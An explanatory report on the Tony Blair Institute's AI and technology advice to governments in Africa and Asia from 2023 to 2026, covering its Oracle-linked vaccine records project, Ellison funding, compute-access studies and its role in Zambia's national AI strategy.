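# The Tony Blair Institute's advice on AI to governments in Africa and Asia, 2023–2025

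## How the institute came to advise governments on technology, 2008–2022

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a London-based not-for-profit consultancy and think tank. Tony Blair, the British prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded it in 2016 and still chairs it. The institute places advisers inside governments and publishes policy papers, and by the end of 2024 it had a presence in more than 40 countries. Between 2023 and 2025 it urged governments in Africa and Asia to adopt AI, and it helped Zambia write a national AI strategy. Its largest known donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who founded Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud services to customers including governments. Critics, including former staff, say the institute's advice has promoted Oracle's products, which the institute denies.

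Much of the institute's advice concerns compute, digital public infrastructure and national AI strategies. The institute uses "compute" to mean the capacity to store, process and transfer data at scale, including chips, data centres, networks and software, while many writers on AI use it to mean only chips. Digital public infrastructure is the set of shared digital systems on which many public services run, such as digital identity, payments and data exchange. A national AI strategy is a government document, usually not a law, that sets goals, priority sectors, institutions and rules for AI.

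### From the Africa Governance Initiative to the institute

In 2008, a year after leaving office, Blair set up the Africa Governance Initiative, which sent advisers to work alongside African presidents and their officials but did not initially focus on technology. It worked with the governments of Sierra Leone, Liberia and Guinea during the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. In 2016 Blair merged it with the other bodies he had created since leaving office, and funded the new organisation's launch from the reserves of his old commercial advisory business.

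The institute is a private company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders. It has members instead, who hold the votes that shareholders would have. Blair is the only member and takes no pay, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025). When people say that he owns the institute, they are referring to this sole membership, under which he can ultimately decide who runs the company but cannot receive dividends.

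One arm of the institute advises governments and the other does policy research. The advisory arm grew directly out of the Africa Governance Initiative and kept that organisation's way of working.

### Inside the leader's office

The method comes from Blair's second term. In 2001 he set up a small team, known as a delivery unit, to check whether British ministries were keeping the government's main promises on hospitals, schools, crime and transport. Michael Barber, an education adviser, ran it. In a delivery unit's work, the president or prime minister picks a handful of priorities, and the unit turns each into targets with dates. It then collects figures from the responsible ministry and works out why some targets are slipping. At regular meetings, the leader goes through those figures with the minister and decides what to change. A delivery unit has few staff and little formal power, but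 ministries cooperate with it because the leader reads its reports.

A country team is the group of institute staff who work with or inside one government. Blair's meetings with foreign leaders have often preceded the institute's work abroad, according to *Inside Tony Blair's Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, the Brazilian newsroom Agência Pública's version of a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale. If the leader agrees, advisers, some of them hired locally, work beside civil servants and draw on specialists elsewhere in the institute. In Kenya they supported a Presidential Delivery Unit. In Rwanda they helped establish two units for policy and coordination, and worked with *imihigo*, the performance contracts that officials sign.

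When the Africa Governance Initiative began in 2008, no African president's or prime minister's office had a delivery unit. According to the institute's own count, about half of African governments had one by 2021. The count does not measure results such as clinics built or children taught.

The arrangement gives advisers unusual access. An ordinary consultant wins a contract from a ministry and reports to an official there. Advisers who help prepare the president's reviews see figures from many ministries, know what worries the president, and are nearby when someone asks how to register a whole population for a vaccine. Awo Ablo, then the institute's executive director of external relations, called it a relationship of trust, because the institute backs a leader's own reform plans and brings no outside agenda. Ablo was speaking to Lindquist (2020), in *Tony Blair Institute teams with Oracle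 to fight disease outbreaks in Africa*, an article Oracle published on its own website.

Sometimes the partner government pays for the institute's help. UnHerd (2023), a British news site, reported that the fee is often hefty and that some insiders see the institute as a version of the American consulting firm McKinsey for world leaders. In other cases a donor pays, which makes the help easier for a government to accept. For example, a Gates Foundation grant record, *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2024), commits $1.3 million over 24 months to support digitisation at Ethiopia's Ministry of Revenue. A second Gates Foundation record with the same title (2025) commits $350,000 over 25 months to strengthen the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, partly as a hub for uses of AI in health.

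### The vaccination records system

During the pandemic, the institute used this access to bring governments the Oracle Health Management System. On 23 November 2020, the institute and Oracle announced that African governments would use the system to run vaccination campaigns. Oracle (2020) named Ghana and Rwanda as the first users and reported talks with more than thirty other countries. Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair Institute and Oracle combine to launch cloud-based vaccine management* and Lindquist also list Sierra Leone among the first users.

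The system created an electronic health record for each person in a cloud database when they were vaccinated. It was to cover yellow fever, polio, measles and HPV (the virus behind most cervical cancer), and then COVID-19 once vaccines reached Africa. People vaccinated against COVID-19 would receive a QR code as proof for work and travel. The system's web application could also store symptoms and test results. Ghana began with yellow fever, and Oracle reported that over 73,000 people were vaccinated and registered in the first eight days. Rwanda planned to start with HPV when its secondary schools reopened.

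Oracle supplied the cloud database. Participating countries were to get the system and support free for ten years, until about 2030, and Blair said each country would own its data. Oracle promised to meet the strictest national rules on where data may go, but it did not say in the announcement where the servers were or what it would charge after the ten years.

The second omission matters because of vendor lock-in, when a customer depends on one supplier because moving data and services to another would cost too much. Agência Pública reported that Rwanda's government issued a tender for a database management system in 2021, explaining that it paid very high costs for Oracle support and licences and wanted something affordable. The tender was not about the vaccination records, but it suggests what a customer may have to pay when the free period ends.

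Both partners had plans well beyond vaccines. Lindquist wrote that the eventual goal was a single system of digitised health records for the whole continent. Mike Sicilia, the Oracle executive whose group developed the system, talked of connecting it to fingerprint identification, which could then help with travel, voting and taking part in the digital economy. Blair called the project a great test case for using technology across the entire economy. These plans were close to what the institute later recommended as digital public infrastructure.

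It seems to have gone badly as a test case, at least in Ghana, where the COVID-19 campaign ran on different software. The fullest account is *Using Digital Tools for COVID-19 Vaccinations* (2023), a set of interviews with Ghanaian health staff by Results for Development, which helped to supply their tablets. Early in 2021 a working group met in Dodowa, near Accra, and decided to record each vaccinated person individually, where earlier campaigns had only counted totals. To do this, the Ghana Health Service added a COVID-19 registry to DHIS2, the free and open-source software it had used for national health statistics since 2012, and quickly rolled the registry out to every district. By December 2022 Ghana had delivered more than 21.4 million doses.

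Results for Development describes the campaign as the first in which Ghana used digital tools to record vaccination details. That is hard to reconcile with Oracle's 73,000 registrations in late 2020. The most likely explanation is that Oracle's system was little used after its first campaign, but neither source confirms or rules this out.

Later evidence fits that reading. Sarpong-Nyamekye, Matus and colleagues (2023), in *Health Data Ecosystem Mapping*, a study for the German development agency GIZ, surveyed regional IT managers in all sixteen of Ghana's regions and described five systems that support immunisation, none of them Oracle's. They also listed as a gap the lack of digital immunisation certificates, which Oracle's QR codes were supposed to provide. A project that ran from 2022 to 2025 upgraded the child-health part of the DHIS2 tracker for national use, according to *Digital Innovation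 in Pandemic Control*, a page by PATH, one of the project's partners. The 2023 survey is very unlikely to have missed a system in wide use, though this doesn't prove that Ghana formally dropped Oracle's. What happened in Rwanda and Sierra Leone is unclear.

In 2020 Ablo had argued for Oracle on the grounds that many countries' existing systems start to break down at tens of thousands of records a day. Ghana's software had faults, and users complained to Sarpong-Nyamekye and colleagues of server errors and of typing the same data into two systems. But the recurring complaint in the Ghanaian accounts was about internet connections and the money to pay for them, which a better cloud database would not have fixed. Outside the cities, vaccination teams wrote names on paper and a data officer typed them in at the end of the day.

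### The Ellison donations and the institute's income

Ellison's large donations came after the vaccine project was under way. Blair and Ellison had known each other much longer, at least since 2003, when Ellison gave supplies to 40 specialist schools and the two posed for photographs at Downing Street. Agência Pública reported that the Larry Ellison Foundation gave the institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has pledged $218 million since. *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*, by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, puts the total donated or pledged since 2021 at £257 million or more. This is the same money, since the two dollar figures add up to $348 million, or about £257 million at $1.35 to the pound.

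Very few think tanks have a turnover as large as the institute's, which was $145.3 million in 2023. Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two of the best-known British think tanks, each had an income of about £4.3 million. The comparison makes the institute look somewhat larger as a think tank than it is, since neither of the others runs a consultancy in dozens of countries. Pay at the institute also rose, from $400,000 for its best-paid director in 2018 to $1.26 million for its top earner in 2023.

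In 2024 the institute had a turnover of $161.3 million and an average of 786 employees. It made a loss of $1.2 million before tax and started work in eight new countries. The 2024 accounts, published in October 2025, were still the latest when Amin and Geoghegan (2026) wrote about the institute's finances on 25 September 2026 in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*.

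In its summary of those accounts, the institute praises its diversified funding model but does not say how much of the income comes from governments and how much from donors. In *What does the Tony Blair Institute actually do?*, a hostile column in the left-wing *Morning Star*, Hughes put income for 2022 at $121 million and wrote that most of it came from advising foreign governments.

Hughes reports that turnover grew by 49 per cent in 2022, which implies about $81 million in 2021 and brings the total for 2021 to 2023 to nearly $350 million. If the institute counted all of Ellison's $130 million as turnover in those years, his foundation supplied a little over a third. Governments could still have supplied more than half, but not much more, because there were other donors too. Ellison's foundation was therefore probably not paying for most of the institute, though few organisations could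 lose a third of their income without shrinking badly.

The distinction between fees and donations is also not always clear. In 2018 the institute's spokesperson said that a subsidiary of a Saudi media group had donated money for work on modernisation and reform in Saudi Arabia. Such money is formally a donation, but it pays for advice to a particular government.

Companies also pay the institute to join its corporate network. Membership starts at $25,000 a year, according to internal documents that Amin and Geoghegan obtained. An unnamed source told Geoghegan that at least one company had paid £500,000 to join (*Tony's minor tantrum*, 2026). The institute did not answer when the journalists asked how much the network had raised.

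### Technology spreads through the country work

Geoghegan and colleagues found in the institute's financial documents that in 2020 it offered technology-related support in about one in five of the countries where it worked, and by 2022 in more than four in five. This is a loose measure because it counts countries rather than hours or money, so a single adviser on vaccine records could be enough for a country to be counted.

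Even so, a fourfold rise in two years is too large to be an accident of labelling, and it has at least two possible explanations. One is the pandemic, which began before the large donations did and left health ministries needing a way to track doses. The other is Ellison's money, which some former staff told the journalists had turned the institute from development work towards selling technology, Oracle's in particular. The dates fit both explanations. Blair was already publicly enthusiastic about digitising whole economies in November 2020, so the donations did not create his enthusiasm, but they paid for a much larger organisation to act on it.

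The change outlasted the pandemic. In 2024, more than 90 per cent of the institute's 122 active projects involved what it calls technology-driven support, though this figure counts projects and so is not exactly comparable with the earlier series. The institute was also already working on a draft AI policy for Ethiopia in 2020.

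## The papers on computing power and AI in government, December 2023 to April 2025

The institute published general advice on AI while its country teams worked inside governments. Its main papers from this period are two studies of which countries have computing power, published in December 2023 and November 2024, and an April 2025 paper on how African governments should use AI.

The Tony Blair Institute's *How a Pan-African Roadmap Can Unlock the Potential of AI*, a commentary from September 2023, made some of the argument before these papers appeared. The institute wanted the African Union to adopt one strategy for the continent, covering data, infrastructure, skills, finance, international collaboration and regulation. Its main reason for acting together was cost. South Africa and Morocco had supercomputers, but large machines were too expensive for most countries to buy alone, and Morocco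 was not sharing its own, the most powerful on the continent. The institute suggested a pan-African project modelled on the European Union's shared supercomputers. It also reported that it had helped Senegal become the first African member of the Global Partnership for AI, an international forum on responsible use.

### Counting compute in 55 countries

The institute designed its first compute study in June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. That December, techUK (2022), a trade association for British technology companies, published an article that called the project a "National Compute Index".

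For *State of Compute Access* (2023), the Tony Blair Institute commissioned Omdia, a technology research firm, to audit 55 countries on 25 indicators in seven categories. Because the institute defines compute broadly, the audit covered servers, cloud data centres, undersea cables, training programmes, software engineers and power cuts as well as chips. The World Bank later adopted the definition in one of its reports.

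The institute sorted countries into groups. Nigeria and Indonesia were "Rising Giants", along with India and Brazil, because their stock of servers was growing very fast and the state had played a central part. Rwanda was "Nascent", along with Greece, Poland and Thailand, because investment in data centres had begun but too few people had the skills to run them. Ethiopia and Ghana were "Emerging", an even earlier stage than "Nascent", along with Hungary and Romania.

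These groups are only a rough guide. The institute described the Emerging countries as having very unstable power grids, but the group included Hungary, which doesn't seem to fit that description. It also placed Poland in the "very early stages" of compute development, yet a year later it ranked Poland 14th, up three places, so Poland had apparently been 17th out of 55 countries.

The best-known finding is that in 47 per cent of the countries, none of Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered parallel computing from a local data centre. In parallel computing, many chips work on parts of one job at the same time, as they do when they train or run an AI model. The figure covers only where these three suppliers keep their machines. A company in Accra can still rent the same chips in Europe over the internet, though with a longer delay and under foreign law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich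 countries, uses a narrower but cleaner method in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. It counts the places where large cloud companies keep hardware suited to AI, and leaves out cables, skills and electricity.

Some of the institute's indicators also favoured its conclusion. A country scored higher if the big American cloud companies offered AI services there and if companies such as Amazon and Microsoft ran training programmes. The institute then concluded that countries with the strongest relationships with large technology providers would be best placed to provide computing infrastructure. This may well be true, but the index cannot establish it because it partly measures those relationships.

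The institute's advice to countries with little compute was fairly cautious. It said they should review what they have, train people, share machines with neighbours and attend to the electricity supply. It wrote that a stable grid would bring greater returns in the long run than a supercomputer, though a supercomputer might bring some prestige.

The proposal for a Compute Development Fund was bolder. Governments, companies and philanthropists would pay into the fund, which would subsidise access to AI servers and add to countries' own investment in data centres. Alongside it, a reserve of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, would serve as collateral for further borrowing.

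Chips make poor collateral, however, because they lose value quickly. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*, the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's chips was improving by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the same money buys 3.7 times as much computing after five years, so a five-year-old chip should be worth roughly 27 per cent of its original price, unless chips are scarce. A lender would want either chips worth much more than the loan or a short loan, and neither suits a poor country building a data centre. The institute did not say how large the fund should be or who would bear the losses.

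### The 2024 edition

For the second edition, the institute added twelve countries, bringing the total to 67. Most of the new ones were low- or middle-income countries, including Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Mozambique, the Philippines and Vietnam. The institute also dropped seven indicators that closely tracked others or made little difference, and added four: growth in the number of servers, demand for AI skills, clean energy and energy independence. These changes were reasonable, but they mean a country's overall position in 2024 is not strictly comparable with its position in 2023.

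The institute reported that Europe and North America had 60 per cent of the world's installed servers and 17 per cent of its people. Counting servers is a crude way to measure the gap, since a cheap general-purpose machine counts as much as one full of AI chips. The institute acknowledged in the same edition that rich countries were replacing many old servers with a few powerful ones, and that server numbers would become a less useful indicator.

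Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in a later institute paper, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, cited estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent. Everyone else, including Europe, shares the remaining 10 per cent. By this measure, the gap between most of Europe and Africa is smaller than the server count suggests.

The other prominent number is that sub-Saharan African countries have an average of 87 blackouts a year, against one in North America. This is probably the study's figure of 7.3 outages a month multiplied by 12. It doesn't include how long the blackouts last, which affects how much is spent on diesel. Still, the difference is large enough to support the basic point that a data centre in much of Africa needs its own backup power, which makes computing there more expensive.

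Growth figures need more care because many start from a very low base. The number of servers in sub-Saharan Africa rose by 25.8 per cent, compared with a global average of 14.6 per cent, but the region still had only about as many as Spain. The institute also cited a 20,000 per cent increase in Israel's data-centre floor space, from 4,000 square feet to 804,000, as evidence that public investment attracts more investment.

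Neither edition connects the indicators to results. A minister can learn from them that the country has few data centres or too few engineers, but not whether the existing machines are busy, whether local firms can afford to use them, or whether another data centre would improve any public service.

### Building, sharing or renting

The more useful part of the 2024 edition explains what governments can do if they lack computing power, and how much control they give up with each choice.

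Building its own data centres gives a government the most control, since it owns the machines and decides who may use them, but it is expensive. The institute reported that construction costs in Singapore had reached $11.40 per watt. At that rate, a medium-sized site of 12 megawatts would cost about $137 million. The government still has to import the chips, possibly under American export restrictions, and its machines may be well behind those of the leading countries.

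Countries can spread the cost of computing power by sharing it. Estonia has little of its own but uses LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, through the EU's joint programme. However, researchers in a country that relies on sharing depend on a machine in another country and have to send their data there. Many African countries heavily restrict sending data abroad, so a similar arrangement would require them to change their laws and trust their neighbours.

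Renting from a large cloud company is usually the quickest option, but it gives up the most control. The US CLOUD Act can require American providers to hand over data even when the server is in another country. Few competitors can offer the same scale, which weakens a government's negotiating position. Foreign aid can cover some of the cost until it runs out, for instance through the computing credits that the US State Department and NVIDIA have offered to emerging economies.

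The institute did not recommend one option for every country, but it treated the fear of dependence largely as an obstacle. It wrote that "narratives of digital colonialism" made poorer countries reluctant to work with large technology companies and kept many from building compute efficiently. Some of this reluctance seems reasonable, given the institute's own account of the CLOUD Act.

### AI as a remedy for weak government

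The third paper, *Governing in the Age of AI* (Chimboza and Waita, 2025), moved from computing power to what governments should do with it. It argued that three weaknesses hold African governments back: they lack money, skills and infrastructure ("capacity deficits"); they lack reliable data about their own populations ("information asymmetries"); and their ministries duplicate or obstruct each other's work ("fragmented institutions"). Chimboza and Waita call the way each weakness worsens the others a "doom loop".

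Their answer is a dual-track strategy. On one track, governments quickly put AI to use in health, education, agriculture and administration, where people will notice the results. On the other, they build what AI needs over the longer term, such as digital identity systems, trained staff and rules. The recommendations come in five groups:

- **Leadership:** a national AI strategy, and a National AI Council with the backing of the president or prime minister.
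- **Infrastructure and data:** wider internet coverage, digital public infrastructure, and a National Data Office to set standards.
- **Skills:** AI education, innovation units in ministries, and small language models that can run on a phone or laptop.
- **Adaptive regulation:** trials of new systems under supervision, and a platform that shows leaders in real time how policies are going.
- **Compute:** a mixture of national, regional and cloud facilities, shared where possible.

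To pay for this, Chimboza and Waita proposed an AI-Financing Compact. Development banks and other lenders would offer cheaper loans, and in some cases debt relief, to governments that adopt AI. Companies would share the cost of infrastructure, partly through special bonds. "AI-readiness scorecards" would track each country's progress and inform debt negotiations.

The compact might well attract money, since lenders already attach conditions to debt relief. But it would also reward governments for adopting a particular technology, whether or not that was the best way to improve a service. A health minister who could save more lives with nurses and refrigerators would have a financial reason to buy software instead. It would be better to tie the money to results, such as shorter waiting times. The paper mentions funding linked to outcomes, but it makes AI adoption a core criterion of the compact.

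### Irembo and the cost of waiting

The paper's most instructive example is Rwanda's Irembo platform, which gives people online access to more than 100 government services, including civil registration, identity documents and land services. Chimboza and Waita wrote that it had cut processing times by 80 per cent and saved citizens 40 million working hours a year. Their only source is Irembo's own website, but the second figure is believable because it comes to about three hours a year for each of Rwanda's roughly 14 million people.

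The paper acknowledges that Irembo did all this without AI. It suggests adding chatbots, fraud detection and predictions of what users will need, but does not estimate how much these would help. There is little processing time left to save. If a permit used to take ten days and now takes two, ordinary software has already saved eight days and AI can save at most two more. AI could still be worthwhile in other ways, such as helping people who cannot read the forms.

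In Malawi, the institute's own team combined scattered data into one register of farmers, used a mobile app to verify almost 3 million records, and built a machine-learning model to sort farmers by productivity and land. Chimboza and Waita report that the government could then allocate subsidies more efficiently, but they do not say by how much, or how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the register.

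The papers' main financial argument is that the greatest risk to African governments is "the far greater long-term cost of inaction", but they contain no estimate of that cost or of the cost of adoption. The claim would need evidence that AI brings more benefit than spending the same money on ordinary digitisation, or on teachers and clinics.

The education trials come closest to a comparison of national costs, but their results, though promising, are still far from one. Students who used an AI maths tutor for half an hour twice a week over eight months scored significantly higher than those who did not, but the source cited is the results page of Khan Academy, which supplies such software. In a World Bank pilot in Nigeria, students who used chatbots in an after-school programme outperformed their peers after six weeks, though some of that gain may have come from the extra lessons.

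The harm from delay also depends on what a government is delaying. Chips provide 30 per cent more computing for the same money each year, so a government that waits two years gets about 70 per cent more for its budget. A population register does not get cheaper in the same way, and many other services depend on it. The argument for hurrying is therefore quite strong for registers, internet connections and training, but weak for AI hardware.

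### Safety, suppliers and Oracle

The three papers give little space to the dangers of AI. The fullest passage is in the 2023 study, where the institute warned that more computing power could help people carry out cyberattacks, create biological agents or spread disinformation. It also mentioned misalignment, which it defined as systems not doing what their users and developers intended. But this warning was part of its advice to advanced computing nations. The institute advised countries with emerging compute on cybersecurity but not on these other risks.

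Chimboza and Waita wrote about bias, privacy and a way for citizens to complain, but did not discuss misalignment or deliberate misuse. The most obvious omission is misuse by governments. They wanted to link identity, health, school and welfare records and give the leader's office a live view of them, or at least of the policies they feed into. A government could use the same links to find and punish its opponents. They called for "privacy-preserving guardrails" but did not specify what these would be. Former staff have since alleged that the institute removed sections on risk from its work.

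In these papers, the institute warned against relying too much on foreign technology and wanted data to be portable between systems. It did not explain what a government should put in a contract so that it can leave a supplier. That advice would have been among the most useful for a customer like Rwanda, which had already complained about the cost of its Oracle licences.

None of the three papers recommends buying from Oracle. The text of the 2024 study mentions the company only in a list of large buyers of AI chips, and Chimboza and Waita do not mention it. However, an Oracle employee sat on the steering committee of each compute study. The 2023 committee had thirteen members, including an academic specialist in AI governance, and the 2024 committee also had members from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The institute named the committee members and their employers, but did not tell readers that its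 largest known donor was the foundation of Oracle's founder. Oracle sells cloud services, so it stood to gain if governments followed the papers' general advice.

### How the advice changed in 2026

The institute's later papers address some of these gaps. Song and colleagues, writing in January 2026, defined AI sovereignty as having real choices within a system of mutual dependence. A government can control a part of its AI supply, steer it through regulation and purchasing, or depend on someone else for it, and most will do all three in different areas. Song and colleagues recommended enough domestic computing to run AI in critical services, and long-term contracts with foreign companies for the rest. To limit lock-in, they said contracts should require open interfaces, compatibility with several clouds, and data and models that a government can move elsewhere. This practical advice was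 missing in 2025.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact*, published in February 2026 for a summit in India, went further in putting ordinary administration first. The institute told governments to digitise their basic records before adding advanced AI, and not to publish AI strategies unconnected to budgets or procurement. It warned that countries that build data centres before they have reliable power or enough customers may be left with assets nobody uses. This advice is much closer to what Irembo's record supports.

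The February paper also covers misuse and misalignment. Its examples of misalignment are mostly models that work badly in other languages or hospitals, which is a narrower problem than the one the institute described in 2023. The paper mentions that low- and middle-income countries are exposed to "donor-driven conflicts of interest" but does not discuss the institute's own donors.

One of the institute's favourite examples, a planned data centre in Kenya, has gone badly. Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, announced the $1 billion project in 2024 and said it would run on geothermal power. The institute cited it in the 2024 compute study, Chimboza and Waita offered it as a model of partnership with companies, and Song and colleagues called it a landmark. By June 2026 the project had run into problems with power supply and government policy, according to allAfrica's *Africa's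 AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) reported that a flagship Kenyan project, almost certainly the same one, had been suspended. In September, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) still described it as Microsoft's most stalled project in Africa.

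## Advice inside governments: Zambia's AI strategy and other partners, 2024–2025

The institute wrote its papers for governments in general, but in Zambia its staff helped the government write a national AI strategy. This is the best-documented case of the institute advising a particular country on AI.

### How Zambia wrote its strategy

Felix Mutati, then Zambia's minister of technology and science, announced the collaboration at an AI conference in Lusaka. *Zambia Embarks on AI Initiative, Collaborates with Global Partners for Strategic Framework* (Ranjan, 2024) reported on 3 July that the government was working with the institute on the strategy and with the European Union on a bill to help start-ups. Mulenga, a journalist for CAJ News, reported that Mutati also named Finland as a partner and planned to launch the strategy on 24 October, the sixtieth anniversary of independence. The ministry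 launched it four weeks later, on 21 November 2024 (Ranjan, 2024, *Zambia Unveils AI Strategy to Accelerate Digital Transformation and Economic Growth*).

It is less clear how much of the strategy was left to write when the institute became involved. ITWeb Africa's undated *Zambia confirms completion of AI strategy* reported that the government had finished its draft and would hold an AI conference the following month. If that was the Lusaka conference, a draft existed before Mutati announced the work with the institute. But Mutati said at the Lusaka conference that the government was still writing the strategy, according to CIO Africa's *Zambia To Establish An AI Framework*. The institute may have taken part from the start without being mentioned, or joined late and improved officials' existing draft.

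At the launch, Mutati credited Zambian experts with developing the strategy and thanked Finland and the institute for their support, according to Zambia Monitor's *Zambia launches artificial intelligence strategy to boost digital economy*. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, says the institute provided technical assistance. It also lists a contribution from Open Spaces, a programme of USAID, which was then the American government's aid agency.

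Open Spaces was unusual among the outside contributors because its purpose was to protect free speech and independent media in Zambia, according to USAID (2024). Its members included the media charity Internews and the local group Bloggers of Zambia, according to Internews' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adoption by Civil Society Organizations (CSOs) in Zambia* (2024).

The strategy covers 2024 to 2026. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026) has those years in its title but 2025–2027 in its description, and the OECD's *AI initiatives from Zambia* gives 2025 as the start year. The later dates are probably a mistake or left over from a draft. The Lusaka Times' *RAM 2.0 consultation to guide ethical, inclusive AI for economic growth* (2026) reports that in June 2026 both the ministry and a UNESCO official said the strategy would expire that year.

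### What the strategy contains

The government aims to make Zambia a home for companies that build AI for poorer countries, and to use AI in health, agriculture, education, mining, climate and public services. Mutati told an audience in the copper-producing region that AI would improve exploration and help the country reach its target of 3 million tonnes of copper a year.

CIPIT's *Zambia's National AI Strategy*, a summary by a Kenyan research centre on technology law, describes six pillars: regulation, skills, infrastructure and data, research, use in particular industries, and international partnerships. Most of the detail concerns who should do what:

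- **National AI Council:** a group of experts that advises the government and oversees the strategy.
- **Technical Working Groups:** one for each main sector, to solve practical problems and supervise projects.
- **Smart Zambia Institute:** the existing e-government agency, which brings AI into ministries and public services.
- **Zambia Information and Communications Technology Authority:** the telecoms regulator, which takes on AI rules and ethics.
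- **Emerging Technologies Centre of Excellence:** a new centre for research and foreign partnerships.

The strategy also has a monitoring framework, with indicators, mid-term and final evaluations, and public reports. However, the summaries by the OECD, CIPIT and the Global Center do not mention a budget. They cover the councils and phases in some detail, so they would probably have mentioned a budget if there were one. In February 2026 the institute told governments not to publish AI strategies unconnected to budgets or procurement, and the one it had helped Zambia write seems to be one such strategy.

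The strategy includes principles of fairness, transparency, privacy and non-discrimination, and gives the data protection commissioner a role in enforcing them. It also follows UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles. These commitments are sensible, but none is binding. The summaries do not discuss misalignment or the deliberate misuse of AI, two dangers also missing from the institute's advice to countries with little compute.

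Zambia's Data Protection Act of 2021 already gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with some exceptions, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* (2026). A person could use this right to object to a fully automated refusal of bail. But the Global Center doubts that the government can enforce new AI rules when it has struggled to enforce this Act.

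The strategy's principles are hardest to apply to Safe City, a police surveillance system. The Chinese company ZTE won the contract in 2013, and the system has cost about $250 million, mostly funded by Chinese bank loans. It reportedly includes thousands of cameras that can recognise faces and number plates, and no specialised independent body oversees the AI. The institute is not to blame for the system, which is much older than its work on the strategy, but the principles are voluntary and do very little to restrain the system.

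In *Decoding Zambia's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, Nyakundi and Chetty (2025) judged the division of responsibilities to be a reasonable basis for accountability. They mainly criticised the government for consulting many organisations without meaningfully including marginalised groups, such as farm workers and miners who might lose work to the systems the strategy promotes.

### What Zambia had done by late 2026

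The strategy has three phases, and the first was due to end 100 days after the launch. Zambia has started much of the practical work but appears to have fallen behind on institutions and law.

| Phase, counted from the launch | Planned work | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 days, to about 1 March 2025 | Governance bodies, pilot projects, global partnerships | Several pilots and partnerships; Council still "proposed" in July |
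| First year, to November 2025 | Regulation, AI literacy, AI in education | No AI law by July; new data protection bill not yet in parliament |
| Second year, to November 2026 | Wider use of AI, better infrastructure, compliance | Pilots and training; plan to study a national AI data centre |

The evidence on the Council is indirect. The Oxford institute still called it "proposed" in July 2026, sixteen months after the first phase should have ended, but it may have copied the strategy's wording. There is stronger evidence that the data protection bill was delayed. The cabinet approved the bill in principle in April 2025, with provisions on AI, and more than a year later the Oxford institute reported that ministers had not yet presented it to parliament.

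The practical projects are mostly small. In October 2026 the ministry was piloting Njila.ai, a career guidance service for young people (Whitehead, *Zambia Pilots AI Career Guidance Platform to Link Vocational Training With Jobs*, 2026). In August the UN Development Programme (UNDP) invited university students to build AI tools for five public bodies, including one to check documents for the tax authority. UNDP offered the students free use of GPUs at two Zambian universities for three months (*Call for Applications*, 2026). This is a cheap way to find out whether a tool is useful before a ministry buys anything.

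The biggest agreement is with Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which signed a memorandum with the Smart Zambia Institute in 2026. It aims to bring AI-powered services to all 25 ministries, train 5,000 technology workers by 2028 and study whether to build a national AI data centre. Kasali Musenge, the government's chief technology officer, warned at the signing that "Dependence on external technical expertise is a form of digital sovereignty risk" (ITWeb Africa, *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't*, 2026). *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in August senior officials also attached conditions on sovereignty to AI talks with China.

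By November, Huawei was training Zambian officials in subjects that included the national AI strategy, according to Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026). The institute had helped write that strategy. Huawei, a Chinese supplier, competes with Oracle in cloud services, so whatever influence the institute gained from this work did not keep Oracle's rival out.

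### How much came from the institute

The institute gave technical help, and the minister publicly thanked it. Little else about its role is certain. Neither the ministry nor the institute appears to have published the drafts or the institute's comments on them, so it is impossible to say who proposed any particular part.

Zambia's strategy resembles the institute's general advice, but Zambian officials could have taken most of it from the African Union's strategy, which came out the same year. Chimboza and Waita recommended a National AI Council in April 2025, five months after Zambia's launch. Mauritius had already proposed one in 2018, and Egypt also has one. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025) found that African strategies generally share the same priorities. They usually focus on agriculture, government and health, and every country lists governance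 and skills among its needs.

The phased plan looks more like the institute's own work, since delivery units typically list tasks for the first 100 days. Even this is a guess, because governments everywhere make 100-day plans. Zambia would very probably have produced a strategy without the institute, since it had many other partners and many of its neighbours were doing the same. The institute may have made the strategy better organised or quicker to finish.

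The institute stayed in Zambia after the launch. In November 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with UNDP to jointly support the government on digital inclusion, public-sector innovation, investment, health systems and climate-resilient farming. UNDP's announcement (2025) does not mention AI or any sum of money, so the agreement shows that the institute remained present but not that it gave further advice on AI. UNDP did not name the institute when it announced the student challenge nine months later.

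### Kenya's strategy had other sponsors

Kenya is a useful comparison because the institute had supported the president's delivery unit there, and Nairobi was one of its main African hubs. If access to leaders were enough to secure a major role in writing an AI strategy, the institute should have had one in Kenya.

The European Union and Germany paid for it instead. GIZ, the German development agency, managed the work, and its AI programme, FAIR Forward, gave technical advice throughout. BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, a German government account of the launch on 27 March 2025, does not name the institute. Sponsors have little reason to list everyone who helped, so the institute may have commented informally, but it was clearly not the main adviser.

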